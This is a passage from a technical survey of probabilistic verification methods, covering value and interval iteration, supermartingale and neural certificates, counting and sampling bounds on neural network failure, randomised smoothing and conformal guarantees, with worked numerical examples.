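According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), PRISM and Storm used value iteration by default to solve these equations. Value iteration starts with 0 for every state except the failure states and applies the equations repeatedly. For the docking robot with its fast action, this gives 0, 0.01, 0.018, 0.0244 and so on. The number after k steps is the probability of damage within k attempts, so it rises towards 0.05 without passing it.

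The iteration usually stops when a step changes the estimates by less than some tolerance, but a small change doesn't mean that the estimates are close to the true values. Suppose each attempt causes damage with probability 0.0001, succeeds with probability 0.0001, and otherwise repeats. The eventual probability of damage is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.001, the iteration stops after the first step, which changes the estimate from 0 to 0.0001, so the reported risk is 5,000 times too low.

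*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that the stopping rule gave accurate enough answers on most case studies. But a verifier that uses it isn't sound. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that until a few years earlier, nobody knew a valid stopping rule, so no model checker offered a guarantee.

Interval iteration adds a second calculation that starts from 1 and falls towards the answer from above. For the first docking example, the gap between the two values after k steps is 0.8ᵏ. After 31 steps, the gap is below 0.001 and the risk must lie between 0.04995 and 0.05095. In the slow example, the same accuracy takes about 34,500 steps, but the verifier can't stop before reaching it.

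The upper calculation can get stuck if the process contains a loop that a policy may stay in forever. For example, suppose a state offers a choice between waiting and docking, and its equation is x = max(x, 0.05). A calculation that starts from 1 stays at 1. The model checker first has to merge such loops so that the equations have a single solution.

Later methods find the upper limit with less computation. Sound value iteration also tracks the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. After one fast docking attempt, the robot is damaged with probability 0.01 and still trying with probability 0.8. If it is still trying, it is in the same state as before, so one attempt is enough to calculate the probability of eventual damage as 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05. Models with more states need more steps, because the undecided cases may be in states with different risks.

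Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration, guesses a slightly higher number for each state, and checks the guess by applying the equations once. A guess of 0.06 for the docking robot becomes 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.058, and this decrease proves that 0.06 is an upper limit. A guess of 0.048 rises to 0.0484, so the method tries again. In bad cases it needs many retries and can be slower than interval iteration.

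### Grids over continuous states

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so there is no finite list of equations. A verifier can divide the range of values into cells and treat each cell as one state. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system is, so the verifier calculates the lowest and highest possible probabilities. The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition probability may lie anywhere within an interval.

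Suppose the state x lies between 0 and 1, and the next state is x/2 plus a random number uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5. The probability that the next state lies in the lower half of the interval is 1 − x. If the interval is split into two equal cells, this probability ranges from 0.5 to 1 for states in the lower cell and from 0 to 0.5 for states in the upper one. With ten equal cells, it varies by only 0.1 within each cell.

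To get a guaranteed limit, the verifier assumes that the probabilities take their worst allowed values at every step. If each of the docking robot's attempts causes damage with probability 0.008 to 0.012 and succeeds with probability 0.15 to 0.23, the risk of damage before success is at most 0.012/0.162, or about 7.4%, and at least 0.008/0.238, or about 3.4%. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) notes that algorithms can find both these limits and the best policy in polynomial time, and that the policy then carries over to the original system. If a network chooses the actions, bound propagation can give the range of its actions over each cell.

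The running time is polynomial in the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 cells per variable, six variables need 10¹² cells, and the table of transitions between pairs of cells could have 10²⁴ entries. The same paper attributes part of the inefficiency to the standard construction, which ignores structure in the system. If the noise in each variable is independent, for example, the intervals allow many combinations of probabilities that can't occur.

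*IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) presents software that builds and solves such models in parallel on large computers, and applies it to a system with 14 variables. Parallel computing divides the work but doesn't slow its growth as variables are added. A grid over 14 variables has 16,384 cells with two divisions per variable and 268 million with four, so it has to be coarse in most variables. The number of variables alone is therefore a poor guide to how tight the resulting probability bounds are.

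These methods need the system's equations, or at least some knowledge of them. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs the intervals from sampled data instead. For an unknown non-linear system, it needs a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant to cover the states between the samples. The method guarantees that the system is safe with at least a stated probability, but the guarantee itself holds only with a stated confidence, because the samples could be misleading.

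### Supermartingale certificates

The check in optimistic value iteration also works without a grid. It needs a function V of the state whose value is, on average, no higher after the next step:

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(current state).

The value of V along a run of the system is then a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. V is used like a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate, except that its value may rise by chance in a particular run.

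If V is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is limited by Ville's inequality:

P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V(starting state)/λ.

We can see why by freezing the value of V as soon as it reaches λ. The average still can't rise, so after any number of steps it is at most the starting value. If a fraction p of runs is expected to have reached λ by then, those runs alone contribute at least pλ to the average, so pλ can't exceed the starting value.

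For example, suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by 0.5 or 1.4 with equal probability. The system fails if x ever reaches 10. With V(x) = x, the expected next value is (0.5 + 1.4)/2 = 0.95 times the present one, so V is a valid certificate and the probability of failure is at most 1/10.

A different V gives a tighter limit on the probability of failure for the same system. With V(x) = x^1.45, the two factors are about 0.366 and 1.629, and their average is 0.997, still below 1. Failure now means that V reaches 10^1.45, or about 28.2, so its probability is at most 1/28.2, or about 3.5%. V(x) = x^2 does not work, because the average factor is (0.25 + 1.96)/2 = 1.105 and V would rise on average.

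A power of about 1.467 makes the average exactly 1 and gives an upper limit of 3.4%. It also gives a lower limit, because the average of V stays at 1, x shrinks towards zero in every run that doesn't fail, and in a failing run x is below 14 when it first reaches or passes 10. The true probability is therefore at least 1/14^1.467, or about 2.1%. The first certificate was valid but overstated the risk by a factor of three to five.

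A certificate of this kind is a stochastic barrier function. It needs no grid and holds for unlimited time, but it doesn't show that the system reaches a goal. To prove that, V must fall on average by at least a fixed ε > 0 at every step until the system gets there. Such a V is a ranking supermartingale, which researchers first used to prove that programs with random choices terminate. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) shows that it also proves that a control system reaches its goal with probability 1, in at most V(start)/ε steps on average.

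Suppose a counter starts at 10 and at each step goes down by 1 with probability 0.6 or up by 1 with probability 0.4. With V equal to the counter, ε is 0.2, so the expected time to reach zero is at most 50 steps. The probability of needing 500 steps or more is at most 50/500, or 10%. Since the counter never moves by more than 1, a second bound by Lechner and colleagues applies, which shrinks exponentially with time and gives about 0.4% for the same probability.

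A reach-avoid supermartingale combines the two ideas. To prove that a system reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ, V must satisfy these conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- V falls on average by at least ε at every other state outside the goal where it is below 1/(1 − ρ).

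If the goal in the example is x ≤ 0.1, we can use V(x) = x to prove that x reaches the goal before it reaches 10 with probability at least 90%. Using V(x) = x^1.45 instead raises this bound to 96.4%.

If the system runs for a limited time, V can also depend on elapsed time. In the example, x can't reach 10 within six steps, because 1.4⁶ is about 7.5, but a certificate that ignores time still gives only a bound of 3.5%. In tests reported by *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026), time-varying certificates proved higher safety probabilities than fixed ones for every system and time limit. The fixed certificates generally needed high-degree polynomials to give useful results. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) finds time-varying polynomials together with a controller. It turns the search into a convex optimisation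 problem by writing the necessary inequalities as sums of squares, which can't be negative. Such searches become slow as the number of variables or the degree grows.

### Training a network to be the certificate

A neural network can represent more complicated functions than a polynomial of low degree. Lechner and colleagues train such a V much as others train Lyapunov functions, with a loop between a learner and a verifier:

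1. The learner samples several possible next states for each state in a training set and estimates the average of V over them. It trains V until this average is far enough below the present value.
2. The verifier checks the condition at every point of a grid, with a safety margin that covers the states between the points.
3. If the condition fails at a point, the verifier returns that point to the learner, which trains on it with more samples.

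In the second step, the verifier divides the range of the noise into small pieces, bounds V over each piece by interval arithmetic, and multiplies each bound by the piece's probability. It can't average samples instead, because the average may be too low by chance.

The margin comes from Lipschitz constants. In the earlier one-variable system ẋ = u, the network halves the distance from zero at every step. Suppose a gust also shifts each new state by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 that averages zero. Let V(x) = |x|, and let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.2, which the system can't leave once inside. Outside the goal, x/2 is at least 0.1 in size, so the gust can't change the sign of the state, and its average effect on V is zero. V therefore falls by |x|/2 on average, which is at least 0.1.

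If the state moves by a distance τ, the change in V(next state) − V(state) is at most τK, where

K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the system's equations and the controller. All three are 1 here, so K = 3. If every state lies within 0.03 of a grid point, V has to fall by more than 0.09 at each grid point, and it does. For starting states between −1 and 1, checking 28 grid points outside the goal is enough to prove that the system reaches the goal with probability 1. The true rate of change is ½, so the margin is six times as large as necessary. The formula for K adds the worst effects of the state and the controller, but here the controller cancels half of the state.

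Lechner and colleagues applied the method to two systems, each with two state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The proof took 559 seconds for a system with linear dynamics and a limited control signal, and 176 seconds for a pendulum that the controller balances upright. They state that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even with the wide spacing of the one-variable example, six variables would need more than 1.5 billion points.

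A year later, *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) introduced reach-avoid supermartingales and trained the controller together with V. The proven probabilities were 93.3% for a linear system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. A simpler extension of ranking supermartingales reached 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two and failed on the third.

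### Why high probabilities needed a new certificate

A failure rate of nearly 10% is far too high for most safety requirements, but the method couldn't easily prove a much lower one. To prove that the system stays safe with 99.9999% probability, V has to rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. If the two sets are 0.5 apart, the Lipschitz constant of V must be about two million, and the grid has to be correspondingly fine.

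One solution uses the fact that V takes time to rise. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) requires V to shrink on average by a factor γ < 1 at every step. If V needs at least N steps to reach λ, the limit on the probability of failure is multiplied by γᴺ. For the quantity that is multiplied by 0.5 or 1.4, with V(x) = x, γ is 0.95 and reaching 10 takes at least seven steps, so the limit falls from 10% to 7%. In one of the paper's navigation tasks, proving 99.9% required V to reach only about 100 instead of 1,000.

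Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of V. It then has to rise only to ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The condition on the average changes accordingly. If W is the network's output, it becomes

ln E[exp(W(next state))] ≤ W(state) − ε.

For the earlier certificate x^1.45, W is 1.45·ln x. W has to rise from 0 to 3.3, whereas x^1.45 had to rise from 1 to 28.2, and the left side of the new condition is 0.0026 below W(state) for every x. In an example with ρ = 99.99%, Badings and colleagues calculate that the new condition allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each direction. With three state variables, this reduces the number of grid points by a factor of more than 200,000.

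They also calculate better Lipschitz constants. The standard method multiplies the largest possible effects of the layers. Consider the network

ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The standard method gives a constant of 10. It pairs the input that most affects the hidden layer with the neuron that most affects the output, although x₁ acts mostly through the other neuron. Badings and colleagues weight each neuron by its effect on the output, which lowers the constant to 6. They then use the identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 to treat half of each neuron as exactly linear, which lets opposite effects cancel and gives the true value, 4. Calculating the constants for their networks took 0.2 seconds, whereas a competing method usually needed more than 100 seconds to find better ones.

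The table compares average times on four systems with two state variables. The earlier method is the paper's own version of the 2022 algorithm, run on the same computer with a 30-minute limit. The controllers and certificates each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons.

| System | Earlier method, 80% | New method, 80% | New method, 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 88 s | 47 s | 42 s |
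| Linear system, harder layout | not finished | 103 s | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 721 s | 77 s | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 252 s | 69 s | 137 s |

Raising the probability now takes little extra computation, but adding state variables still takes a lot. With three variables, the method proved a probability of 99.9999% for one system in 454 seconds. For a planar robot, it proved 99.99% in 400 seconds but didn't reach 99.9999%. With four variables, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts.

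The learner adjusts the controller as well as the certificate, so these figures apply to the controller at the end of the loop and may not hold for the one the engineer supplied. A figure like 99.9999% also requires a very accurate noise model. If gusts stronger than the model allows occur in one run in 10,000, the proof does not cover those runs, and the real guarantee is at best 99.99%.

### Controllers with random weights

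The controller can be random too if it is a Bayesian neural network, which draws new weights each time it runs. The spread of its outputs indicates how uncertain the network is.

Suppose the controller for ẋ = u is u = −wx, where w is drawn at each step from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The next state is (1 − w/2)x, which is closer to zero than x as long as w lies between 0 and 4. A normal distribution is unbounded, so w can always fall outside this range. Even if the chance of this is only 0.0001 per step, it will almost certainly happen at least once within 100,000 steps. Testing finite runs therefore can't establish that the system is safe forever.

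Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues solve this in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) by changing the distribution. They compute a set of safe weights and have the controller reject any draw outside it. A second, deterministic network certifies safety over unlimited time. In the example, the safe set could be all w between 0.2 and 1.8. Every allowed draw then brings x at least 10% closer to zero, so |x| is a certificate. The controller would reject about one draw in 16,000, which hardly changes its behaviour. If the safe set contained only a small part of the distribution, the proof would cover a controller noticeably different from the trained one.

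Treating each draw as noise would also work here. The expected next distance from zero is about |x|/2, so |x| is a supermartingale even without rejecting any draws. But a network with thousands of weights would have thousands of noise variables, too many for a verifier that divides the noise into small pieces.

### Certificates from reinforcement learning

Learning V separately from the controller may be partly unnecessary. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding it for good outcomes. It often also estimates a value function, which gives the total reward the controller can expect from each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, so later rewards count less. Abate and colleagues prove that, with suitable rewards, the value function contains a certificate.

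Suppose a system reaches its goal with probability 0.2 at each step and then stays there, earning a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the value is 10 at the goal and about 6.43 before it. Subtracting the value from 10 gives V = 0 at the goal and 3.57 before it. Before the goal, the expected next V is 0.8 × 3.57 = 2.86, so V falls by 0.71 on average, as a ranking supermartingale must.

The theorem also covers properties that no single goal can express, such as "if the battery runs low infinitely often, the robot recharges infinitely often". For these, the verifier combines the system with an automaton that tracks how far the property has progressed. The theorem holds for both finite and continuous states, but only for controllers that satisfy the property with probability 1.

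Abate and colleagues ran their experiments on a small grid world with finitely many states. They calculated the value function by solving its equations, checked the certificate conditions and confirmed the probabilities with PRISM. If a network learned the value function for a continuous system, the result would only be approximate, so it would still need the kind of check that limits the other methods. Abate and colleagues say their method might scale to such systems, but they haven't yet tested this.

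### Continuous time

A stochastic differential equation describes a system that random noise disturbs continuously:

dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dw.

The first term is the predictable motion, and dw is a random shock with an average of zero. In one dimension, the expected rate of change of V is

V′(x)·f(x) + ½·g(x)²·V″(x).

The second derivative appears because shocks in opposite directions don't cancel if V is curved. The condition on the average is now that this rate must not be positive. For dx = −0.125x dt + 0.5x dw, a continuous version of the earlier example, V(x) = xᵖ works for every power p between 0 and 2. Taking p = 2 shows that the probability that x ever grows tenfold is at most 1/10², or 1%. A ReLU network can't serve as V because it has no second derivative at the points where its slope jumps, so researchers use smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

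In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) build the proof into the training. They divide the states into cells and use interval bounds to calculate how badly V could violate each condition in each cell. Training minimises the total of these possible violations. When the total reaches zero, every condition holds in every cell, and V needs no further check. During training, the program splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions easily.

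They compared this with a 2025 method by Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, which trains V and then checks it. Each successful run proved that the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 95%. In geometric Brownian motion, both the drift and the noise are proportional to the state.

| System | State variables | 2025 method | Kong and colleagues | Their number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
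| Pendulum | 2 | 129 s | 423 s | 9,227 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 54 s | 14 s | 607 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | out of memory | 640 s | 7,319 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | not run | 4,241 s | 61,228 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | not run | 114,282 s | 342,208 |

The proof for five variables took almost 32 hours, 27 times as long as the one for four. If the time grew by the same factor again, six variables would take about five weeks. These proofs were for geometric Brownian motion, which is an unusually simple system. When Kong and colleagues trained a controller and a certificate together for a tilt-rotor aircraft, with three state variables and complicated aerodynamics, the program needed almost 23 hours. All the trained controllers succeeded every time in simulations, so the proven 95% probably understates how safe they are.

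For ten variables, they replaced the cells with a million randomly chosen states and adjusted only the last layer of V, which turns the training into a linear program. This took 94 seconds, and the reported probability of success was 99.9994%. But the conditions are guaranteed only outside an unknown region that contains at most 0.013% of the states, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that this guarantee is wrong. In ten dimensions, a box with 0.013% of the volume can span 41% of the range in every direction. If a condition fails anywhere in that region, V is not a certificate and the 99.9994% is unproven.

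## How likely a network is to fail

A property is false if the network breaks it on even one input, however rarely that input occurs. An engineer may therefore prefer quantitative verification, which gives the probability of failure when inputs follow a distribution D.

In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that properties of a whole network should be probabilistic. Training is partly random, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input, and proving that it does would usually be impossible. They also suggest that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs.

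For the two-neuron network, suppose that y > 1 counts as a failure and that both inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The square of inputs has area 4, and each of the four activation patterns covers a triangle of area 1:

- With both neurons active, y = 2x₁, which exceeds 1 where x₁ > ½. This part has area ¾.
- With only the first neuron active, y = x₁ + x₂, which exceeds 1 on an area of ¼.
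- With only the second active, the area is also ¼, by symmetry.
- With both inactive, y = 0 and nothing fails.

The failures cover 1¼ of the 4 units of area, so the probability of failure is 5/16, or about 31%.

As with the property y ≤ 1.5 earlier, an exact calculation is only as good as the distribution D it uses. Mangal and colleagues note that D is usually unknown but that one can approximate it from data. The approximation is hardest for unusual inputs, which are scarce in the data and may be the ones that cause failures.

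### Why counting is harder than finding one failure

A verifier can show that a property is false by finding one point, in one activation pattern, where the property fails, but to calculate the probability of failure it has to add up the volumes of the failing regions over all patterns.

The complexity class for such problems is #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which consists of counting the solutions to problems in NP. Counting is at least as hard as finding, because a count above zero shows that a solution exists. It can also be much harder. For example, if every clause of a logical formula has only two entries, a computer can find a solution quickly, but counting all the solutions is #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in #P.

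A network can encode the problem of counting a formula's solutions. For example, the 3-SAT formula from the proof of NP-completeness has four variables, and ten of its 16 assignments are solutions. Suppose the network first rounds each input to 0 or 1. Two ReLU neurons per input can do this with a steep ramp, except for inputs very close to ½. The cube of inputs then consists of 16 equal boxes, one for each assignment, and the penalty s is zero on ten of them. Calculating the share of inputs with s = 0 therefore gives 10/16, apart from a tiny error due to the ramps, and multiplying by 16 and rounding gives the number of solutions.

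*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting a network's failing inputs is #P-complete if the inputs lie on a finite grid. The proof builds on the 2017 translation of 3-SAT, in which Sälzer and Lange had found a mistake, but the result also follows from the corrected translation.

They also give an exact algorithm that works with any complete verifier. For each box of inputs, it uses the verifier to check whether the box contains a failing input and whether it contains a safe one. If the box contains only one kind, it is settled. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in two and repeats the check on each half.

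For the two-neuron network, cutting the square into 16 equal boxes gives four that fail everywhere, ten that are safe and two that are half safe and half failing. The probability of failure therefore lies between 4/16 and 6/16. Splitting each undecided box into four smaller boxes halves this gap, but some boxes always remain undecided because the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 runs through them diagonally, so the algorithm needs a grid with a minimum step, such as 0.01. With five inputs, halving the gap can multiply the number of undecided boxes by 16.

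### Estimating the unsafe share

Marzari and colleagues avoid most of this work with a randomised algorithm called CountingProVe:

1. Sample some failing inputs and cut the box at their median along one input, so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. Toss a coin to decide which side to keep.
3. Repeat until the exact algorithm can count the failing inputs in the remaining box within a fraction of a second.
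4. After s cuts, multiply this count by 2ˢ.

Each failing input survives s coin tosses with probability 1/2ˢ, so the estimate is right on average, wherever the cuts are. A single estimate can still be much too high, so the algorithm multiplies it by 2^−0.02, or about 0.986. By Markov's inequality, the result exceeds the true count with probability less than 0.986. The algorithm runs 350 times and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if all 350 are. This happens with probability less than 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128.

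Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit on the unsafe share. Each limit holds with a probability above 99%. (For both together, the guarantee is about 98.4%, slightly less than the paper states.) These are some of the results:

| Network | Inputs | Exact share | Time | CountingProVe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
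| Small test network | 5 | not finished | 24 h | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 min |
| Small test network | 10 | not finished | 24 h | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu, property 2 | 5 | not finished | 24 h | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

One proposed use is to choose the safest of several networks that all violate a property. The intervals for the five ACAS Xu networks in the paper's main table are too wide for this. All five contain the range from 2.35% to 3.43%, so any of the networks could be the safest.

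*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) introduces ε-ProVe, a related method that returns regions of safe inputs instead of a percentage. The regions are approximate, with guarantees on how tight they are. Once the regions are known, a safety mechanism can block the network's actions outside them, and engineers can retrain the network on the inputs that fail.

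### How many samples are enough

The simplest way to estimate a probability of failure is to draw n inputs from D, run the network on each and count the failures. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. If p is the true probability and p̂ the observed share of failures, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For an error below 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, the right side must be at most 0.001, which requires 38,005 samples. The confidence refers to the random choice of samples. If many people repeated the experiment, at most one in a thousand would get an estimate off by 0.01 or more.

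The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of neurons or inputs. A computer can run a network the size of ACAS Xu 38,005 times in less than a second, and the resulting interval is two percentage points wide. This is narrower than every CountingProVe interval in the table, and it bounds the same quantity with higher confidence. Plain sampling would therefore have been the better method for these networks.

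Sampling takes many samples when failures are rare. Halving ε takes four times as many, so an error of one in a million would take 3.8 trillion. A better bound applies if no failures occur. A network with failure probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = one in a million, this probability falls to 0.001 after about 6.9 million tests. If the network passes them all, its failure rate is below one in a million with 99.9% confidence. A plan that allows one failure needs about 9.2 million tests.

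Running 6.9 million tests takes under 12 minutes on a computer that runs the network 10,000 times per second, but 13 years if each test is a one-minute drive in real time.

Mangal and colleagues propose using symbolic methods, such as abstract interpretation, to reduce the number of samples. Suppose a verifier proves that the network is safe on a region that contains 99% of the inputs from D. The overall failure rate is then below one in a million if the failure rate in the remaining 1% is below one in 10,000, and showing this takes about 69,000 samples instead of 6.9 million. This works if one can calculate the probability of the proven region and draw samples from the rest.

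### Random runs

The same idea applies to systems that evolve at random. Statistical model checking simulates runs of the system and counts how many violate the property, whereas exact analysis of a Markov model solves equations for every state. In 2002, Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons introduced a version that decides after each run whether it needs another.

Suppose we want to know whether a docking robot's risk of damage is below 10%. No finite number of runs can reliably distinguish 9.999% from 10.001%, so the user chooses a margin, for instance from 8% to 12%, within which either answer is acceptable. The test keeps a score that starts at zero:

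- a run with damage adds ln(0.12/0.08), or about 0.405;
- a run without damage subtracts ln(0.92/0.88), or about 0.044.

The test stops and accepts the robot at −6.9, or stops and rejects it at +6.9. If the true risk is outside the margin, the probability of a wrong answer is about 0.1%. The robot in the earlier example has a true risk of 5%, and the test would accept it after about 315 runs on average. With a fixed number of runs, Hoeffding's inequality would require 8,635 for the same margin and confidence. The test takes longest when the true risk is close to 10%, averaging about 2,600 runs.

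Simulation can handle systems with any number of states and neural networks of any size, but it covers only runs of limited length. In a Markov decision process, the user has to fix a policy first, because otherwise the runs have no definite probabilities.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a guarantee about every small change to an input, if we modify the classifier. Randomised smoothing, which researchers also use against word changes in prompts, replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. Given an input x, g returns the answer that f is most likely to give when random noise is added to x. Here the noise in each coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

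Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can move before g's answer may change. If f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B, the answer stays the same within the distance

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If we set p_B = 1 − p_A, this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

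The proof uses the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those consistent with these probabilities. If f recognises a stop sign in 99% of the noisy copies of a picture, this classifier has a flat boundary with the other 1% of the copies beyond it. The boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the picture, a distance of 1.16. If an attacker moves the picture straight towards the boundary by less than that, more than half the copies remain on the correct side, so g still returns "stop sign". Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

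For a neural network, nobody can calculate p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A with 99.9% confidence. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to that class, the bound used for tests without a failure gives a limit of only 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. With 10 million copies, it could reach 4.8σ.

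Unlike the earlier verifiers' certificates, this one has a small chance, here 0.1%, of giving a wrong radius. It also covers only g, so f may still misclassify a picture almost identical to x. To get the protection, users have to deploy g and run many noisy copies for every prediction. In one experiment with 100 copies, this took 0.15 seconds per picture, and g gave no answer for 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. An attacker can try to cause more of these close votes.

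The method only needs f's outputs, so it works with very large networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They certified 49% of test images as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5, and 12% within a radius of 3. Larger radii require more noise, which also makes unaltered images harder to classify. At the noise level used for a radius of 0.5, g classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 44% at the level used for a radius of 3.

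Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) improved on these figures in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, certifying 71% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. They used a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

The radius measures the total length of the change, so its meaning depends on the number of pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by 1/255, the smallest possible step, moves the picture by a distance of 1.52. A radius of 1.16 doesn't cover that change, although bound propagation is often used for this kind of change in smaller pictures. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes with different noise, and mentions a series of negative results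 about smoothing.

### Conformal guarantees

The verifier NNV has a mode for networks that are too large for it to compute exact or approximate reachable sets. This mode relies on conformal inference, a statistical method that uses past measurements to set a limit for a future one. If the limit is the largest of m independent measurements, a new measurement from the same source will probably stay below it.

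Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, use this to build a reachable set from samples:

1. Draw inputs from the region to be checked and run the network on them.
2. Form the convex hull of the outputs, the smallest convex set that contains them all.
3. Draw new inputs, called the calibration set. For each, find the point of the hull closest to the network's output and record the difference.
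4. Use these differences to set a limit on the error, and enlarge the hull by that limit in every direction.

If the enlarged set contains no unsafe output, the verifier reports that the property holds. An earlier version used a small ReLU network instead of the hull, but its reachable set was too hard to compute when many pixels could change.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,230 calibration inputs to give a guarantee with two levels. With at least 99.9% confidence over the draw of these inputs, the output for a new input lies inside the enlarged set with probability at least 99.9%. This guarantee requires at least 9,230 calibration inputs if the limit is the second-largest error, or 6,905 if it is the largest.

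Hashemi and colleagues applied the method to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of a picture. One network, with 14.8 million parameters, marks the lungs in X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels. The analysis took 5.6 minutes on average, with 99.9% coverage and 99.7% confidence. The guarantee covers all 262,144 pixels together. Separate guarantees with a 0.1% chance of error per pixel would give no useful upper limit on the chance of an error somewhere in the picture, because those chances add up to 262. A simpler version, using a box instead of a hull, handled a network with 65.9 million parameters at 99% coverage.

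Tumlin and colleagues tested the mode on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in pictures. They chose three of the 72 properties in a competition set. NNV took about two minutes on each and reported that all three held. They state that the set of outputs NNV computes may be incomplete. The scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* have no separate category for probabilistic answers, so such an answer scores like a proof unless someone produces a valid counterexample.

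The reachable set adds little when checking a single property known in advance. If 6,905 random inputs all satisfy the property, it holds for at least 99.9% of inputs with 99.9% confidence. This is the same guarantee the reachable set gives, but it takes fewer runs and no convex hull. The set is more useful for checking several properties or passing the outputs to another stage of analysis, which NNV supports.

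### Failures that someone looks for

All these estimates concern inputs that arise by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a network misbehaves whenever ten particular pixels of a greyscale image have certain values, out of 256 possible values each. An image with random pixels contains this trigger with probability 256⁻¹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. Neither 6.9 million tests nor a conformal guarantee would reveal the problem, but anyone who knows the trigger can cause a failure every time.

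Mangal and colleagues' argument about unlikely inputs therefore works for gusts of wind and sensor noise, but not for an opponent who chooses the inputs. They argue more convincingly that if almost every trained network fails on some input, a verifier that accepts only networks that never fail will reject almost all of them, which doesn't help anyone choose between them.

The probability that the network is locally robust at an input drawn from D answers part of the objection. This measure takes the worst case over small changes to an input and the average over inputs. The percentages of certified test images in the earlier sections estimate this probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from 10,000 randomly chosen test images is within two percentage points of the true value at 99.9% confidence. The measure covers an attacker who slightly alters a picture drawn from D, but not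 one who can choose any picture.

The failure rate can also rise without an attacker, by an amount that depends on how the inputs change. If no set of inputs becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000. But if 1% of the inputs start to come from a new source that D didn't include, the network may fail on all of them, and the failure rate can rise to about one in a hundred.

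## How large a network can be verified today

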